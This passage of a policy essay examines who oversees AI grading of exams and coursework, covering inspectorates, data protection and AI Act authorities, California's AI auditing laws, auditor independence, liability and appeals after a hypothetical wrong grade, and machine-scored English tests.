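BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reports that Ofqual updated its policy on AI in July 2026 but said its regulatory approach "remains the same". The industry wants Ofqual to move faster. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, whose members include awarding organisations and technology companies, describes a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91 per cent of the time. It omits the project's name and the rate at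 which two examiners would have agreed, both of which an inspector could request. Without them, nobody can judge whether 91 per cent is good.

### School inspectorates

Ofsted, which inspects England's schools, considers whether leaders have made sensible decisions about AI and how its use affects pupils, but does not directly evaluate AI tools (Ofsted, 2025). Inspectors do not have to understand how the software works, and Ofsted says it lacks the evidence to define good use of AI.

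The guidance for September 2026 keeps this approach. Inspectors "do not need to ask" whether a school uses AI, according to the operating guide quoted in Hedlund's article *Ofsted Inspections and AI*, published on the website of a company that sells an AI tutor. If they come across AI, they record how leaders introduced it, what effect it has had, and how the school monitors it and checks its accuracy.

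This could expose a school whose teachers approve thirty marks in a minute, but it would not show whether the marks were right. Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2026) says a full inspection normally lasts two days and most schools have one about every four years. An AI grader may have changed several times between visits.

Ofsted could still, at little cost, have inspectors ask every school they visit which AI products it uses and what has gone wrong, which they are not currently instructed to do. Because Ofsted visits roughly a quarter of schools each year, it would soon know which products are common and which complaints recur. A specialist inspector could then test those products first.

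### Data protection and AI Act authorities

Data protection authorities can intervene in grading even when no education regulator does. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its examinations and calculated grades partly from schools' past results. That August, Norway's data protection authority announced that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades because it considered them unfair and inaccurate as a measure of each pupil's achievement.

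These authorities can demand data, stop an organisation from using it and impose large fines, but they know little about marking. Data protection law also does not let a pupil replace every mark she disputes. In *Nowak*, the EU's Court of Justice gave mixed-up scripts and lost pages as examples of inaccurate examination data. If the handwriting software misread Leila's essay, she could argue that the board had marked words she did not write. She would have a much weaker case if the grader had read every word correctly but undervalued her argument.

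The authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act will have more direct powers over AI graders. They can fine a provider and order it to correct a product or take it off the market. They can also see a high-risk system's source code if documents and tests are not enough to establish whether it complies. Most of these powers will matter little for graders until the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

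How well these powers are used may depend on which body a country gives them to. Italy's AI law of 2025 made the National Cybersecurity Agency its main market surveillance authority. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate advised in 2024 that the data protection authority should supervise most high-risk uses, in cooperation with each sector's regulators. A cybersecurity agency should be good at testing whether a pupil could trick an AI grader with hidden instructions. But neither kind of authority normally employs people who can judge whether a pupil's work in history deserves a 14 or a 17, so both would need to borrow examiners. The Dutch advice is better in this respect because it expects the sector's own regulators to help.

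### University accreditors

Accreditors can ask a university how it assures the quality of its marks, and few universities can risk losing their accreditation. But reviews are often years apart and rely heavily on the university's own documents. The reviewers are mostly academics from other universities, who may use the same AI graders and understand them no better than the university under review does.

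Better records would help inspectors. In *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments*, Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar (2026) propose attaching a record to each AI-written test question. The record would include the question's origin, the model's description of what it tests and what human reviewers did with it. A traffic-light system then approves the question automatically, sends it to a person or rejects it. They tried this on 500 computer science questions.

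A university could keep a similar record for each mark a machine gives. Yaacoub and colleagues add separate checks because a model's explanation may not match its decision. For marks, the best check would be to have an academic re-mark a sample. An accreditor could require this without learning anything about the software.

### California's two auditing laws

Private auditors are easier to expand than public bodies, and California has begun to regulate them. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, neither of which singles out educational products.

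Senate Bill 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. They must employ people with enough technical skill, manage conflicts of interest and report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. The agency can suspend or remove them. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the bill does not require these groups to include teachers or examiners.

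The companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must follow recognised standards where these exist, keep their evidence for ten years and state what they could not examine. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

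The laws define AI broadly enough to include tutors and graders, but they regulate the auditors rather than the products. They cover only audits that check controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 does not require anyone to have an audit before using or selling AI, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the bill's framework voluntary. A district that pays someone to re-mark a thousand machine-marked essays would probably not need a registered auditor, unless another state law required the controls being checked.

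The laws will therefore do little for schools until California requires audits of school products. That requirement could come later, since Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in MLex (2026), sees the laws as the infrastructure for future audit requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them. Duplication is a reasonable concern, but SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept equivalent audits.

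Under SB 813, a court can consider that a system was audited to the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case. A provider therefore could not defeat a claim over faulty marks merely by producing a good report.

### When the audited company pays

Under SB 813, a verification organisation can accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, provided the fee does not depend on the result. The auditor cannot earn more from that assessment by giving a pass, but it could still hope to be hired again. If an annual audit costs $50,000, an auditor that loses a client over a harsh report gives up $250,000 in fees over five years.

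AB 1405 covers some other conflicts of interest. A registered auditor cannot assess its own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It cannot assign anyone to an audit who had significant responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit cannot seek or accept a job with the client while it lasts. Earlier drafts would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets them apply as soon as it ends.

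The auditor must also give its report to the company, but the law does not require either of them to publish it. A school district would need a contract that gives it the right to see the report. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on reports and independence instead of the law's.

An evaluator can depend on a company for access to its models as well as for money. METR, which evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI to investigate a security incident involving the company, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The free access let METR do work it might not have been able to afford, but an evaluator that relies on such access cannot easily continue if the company withdraws it. Testing an AI grader for schools would cost far less, so a public body could pay for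 access.

The best remedy is to stop providers from choosing their own auditors. A regulator could collect a levy from all providers, assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee and recheck some of their work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of a similar arrangement for factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Factories there ordinarily chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors in the new arrangement reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

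The rechecks would work much as they do for pollution, though the quality of an essay is harder to measure. The regulator could have senior examiners re-mark 50 of an auditor's 1,000 scripts. The levy would also help small firms if it rose with the number of pupils using a product. The main drawback is that somebody must run the scheme, and a regulator without enough staff to inspect graders might also struggle to supervise the inspectors.

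### One wrong grade

Suppose nobody had stopped Leila's grader. Her examination board hired a testing contractor to scan the scripts and manage the marking. The contractor licensed the grader from a vendor, which had built it on another company's language model. After that company updated the model, the grader began to penalise long quotations. An examiner with a few seconds for each script approved Leila's 14, and she missed her university place, though each party could have done something to prevent it.

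| Party | Before the results | After somebody finds the error |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Warn customers about the update | Restore the earlier model |
| Vendor | Test the updated grader on scripts with agreed marks | Repair the grader |
| Testing contractor | Compare each day's marks with examiners' marks | Find the affected essays and have people re-mark them |
| Examination board | Forbid untested updates | Correct the grades and tell universities |
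| School | Say nothing, because it has not seen the mark | Ask for a review |
| Examiner | Read the essay before approving the mark | Re-mark it, or report a pattern |

The vendor could have prevented the error most easily, by running a few hundred old scripts overnight. But only the board can change the grade, so it has to answer to Leila even if the fault began elsewhere. For a course grade, the teacher usually fills the last two roles in this chain and can correct the mark the same afternoon.

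Contracts determine who pays for the correction. If examiners spend five minutes on each of 8,000 affected essays and earn $30 an hour, the re-marking costs $20,000. The board may be able to charge the contractor, which may be able to charge the vendor. The vendor will probably find it harder to recover the money from the AI developer, whose standard terms are likely to limit its liability.

The pupils' losses are much larger. If 100 of them start university a year late and each loses $25,000 in future earnings, their losses total $2.5 million, and no contract between the companies gives them any of it. Europe's new product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a year's delayed salary. A pupil would have to rely on national law, and it may be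 hard to prove that she lost her place because of one mark. A regulator's fine would not compensate her.

Governments can also cancel a contractor's contract. Schools Week reported that in July 2026 British ministers considered cancelling Pearson's after marking problems delayed the results of national primary school tests from 7 to 16 July. Cancellation is a powerful threat, but the government would then have to find a new contractor before the next tests. A smaller penalty for each late or wrong result would be easier to impose.

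A board could protect pupils better by promising in advance to re-mark affected scripts free, ask universities to reconsider the pupils and pay a fixed sum to anyone who loses a place. It could then recover the money from its suppliers. Unlike Leila, the board chose the software and can refuse to buy from a vendor that will not allow tests or share the cost of mistakes. That weakens any objection that it would be paying for faults in software it cannot examine.

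### Blaming the person who signed

In this chain, the examiner had the least influence over the software but is the only person whose name is on the mark. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in a 2019 article that the human operator of an automated system can similarly take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

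A veto over grades could easily create such a position. The board can show that a qualified person approved Leila's mark, and the vendor can point out that it told examiners to check every result. Oklahoma's rule carries the same risk because it bars school staff from transferring responsibility to software or its vendor. The rule rightly stops a teacher who ignored an obvious mistake from blaming the software, but it could also leave a teacher answering for a hidden fault in the software.

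A fair employer would ask whether a competent examiner would have caught the error in the time allowed. Boards can test this by planting wrong marks among the real ones and counting how many examiners catch. If examiners with a minute per script usually catch 40 per cent of planted errors, missing one doesn't prove carelessness. But an examiner who catches only 5 per cent may need retraining.

The opposite worry is that nobody takes the blame. The developer says it sold a general model, the vendor says the contractor should have tested the update, and the board says an examiner approved the mark. Both failures can happen at once. The examiner can lose work while the companies keep arguing and nobody fixes the AI grader.

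Kun argues that accountability should ultimately change the AI, because blame is only a means of steering people towards better behaviour. By that standard, dismissing Leila's examiner achieves almost nothing. Making the board answerable to pupils works better, because the board can put pressure on everyone else in the chain.

### Appeals

An appeal can correct a grade only if someone files it. Texas usually charges $50 for each request that leaves the score unchanged. If districts paid that fee in full for reading answers in spring 2026, they spent about $2.6 million, or more than $190 for every score that rose. A large district can treat this as an investment in its ratings, while a small one may send only its most obvious cases.

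The fee does discourage schools from sending in every disappointing score. The state could keep that effect and still help poorer districts by giving each one free requests in proportion to its number of pupils.

In England, pupils usually ask for a review of marking through their school. The examination boards charge a fee, which they normally refund if the grade changes. A review can lower a mark as well as raise it, so a pupil one mark above a grade boundary risks a lower grade. University students have fewer grounds to dispute a mark, because adjudicators do not review academic judgement.

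Bauckham told the House of Commons Education Committee that appeals would become harder if AI marked first. He said a pupil should be able to ask a different human being to look at the work, but the result might cast doubt on other pupils' marks. If a reviewer decides the AI got one answer wrong, the board has to consider every other pupil the same software marked, including those who never appealed.

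He is right that this would be awkward for a board, but it would also help pupils, as the Massachusetts corrections showed. Ofqual already requires a board that discovers a failure through an appeal to take reasonable steps to find the other pupils affected and correct or reduce the harm.

It is hard to tell a systematic fault from an ordinary disagreement. Suppose a fifth of appeals on history essays normally succeed. The board would then expect about 40 successes in 200 appeals, and seldom more than 52 by chance. If 90 succeed, and most of them concern essays with long quotations, the board should re-mark every essay with long quotations. If 43 succeed with no obvious pattern, it can correct those grades and leave the rest. A board should publish such a rule before results day, when it does not yet know how much re-marking the rule will require.

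Running the grader again is no substitute for a human review, and the reviewer should mark the work without seeing the machine's score.

### Credentials that no education regulator oversees

Some important credentials fall outside all these arrangements. Ofqual regulates organisations that have sought its recognition, and its strongest sanction is to withdraw that recognition. A company that sells certificates directly to the public and doesn't need school funding has little to fear from this sanction.

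English tests for university applicants are the clearest example. Software scores the spoken and written answers in the Duolingo English Test, which many universities accept. People review recordings of the test for cheating, but they don't give the essay a second mark as part of that review. Pearson's PTE Academic also relies mainly on automated scoring, though Pearson announced in 2025 that people would check the content of some answers too, partly to catch memorised ones. ETS combines machine and human scores in TOEFL.

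Such tests face some outside checks. For many British visas, the Home Office accepts English tests only from providers it has approved. But universities can often choose which tests to accept for degree courses, and an admissions office may have only the provider's research to rely on. The EU's AI Act may cover some of these tests, since its high-risk list includes software intended to determine admission. A provider could argue, though, that its test merely measures English and that the university decides whom to admit.

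AI companies have also begun to issue credentials. In September 2025 OpenAI announced certificates in AI skills and aimed to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. It said people would be able to prepare for and take the assessment inside ChatGPT. One company could then supply the tutor, the test and the credential, and it would gain from a high pass rate because certified workers are likely to use its products. Ordinary exam boards also profit from entries, but in England a regulator monitors how they attract them.

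Employers can ignore a certificate they do not trust, which gives the company issuing it some reason to keep standards up. That pressure is weak at first, because nobody yet knows how certificate holders perform at work. To earn employers' trust, the company could have an outside body set the pass mark and re-mark a sample of answers, and could publish the results, good or bad.

Universities can do this without waiting for the test companies. Suppose a university admits 400 students with a machine-scored English test and 400 with an examiner-marked test, at scores it treats as equivalent. If 48 of the first group and 24 of the second fail a compulsory first-year writing course, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The groups may differ in other ways, such as the subjects they study, so the university should compare similar students before it raises the score it requires. This comparison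 would miss applicants who were rejected because the machine marked them too low. To find them, the university could offer a short interview or a supervised essay to a random sample of applicants who narrowly missed the required score.
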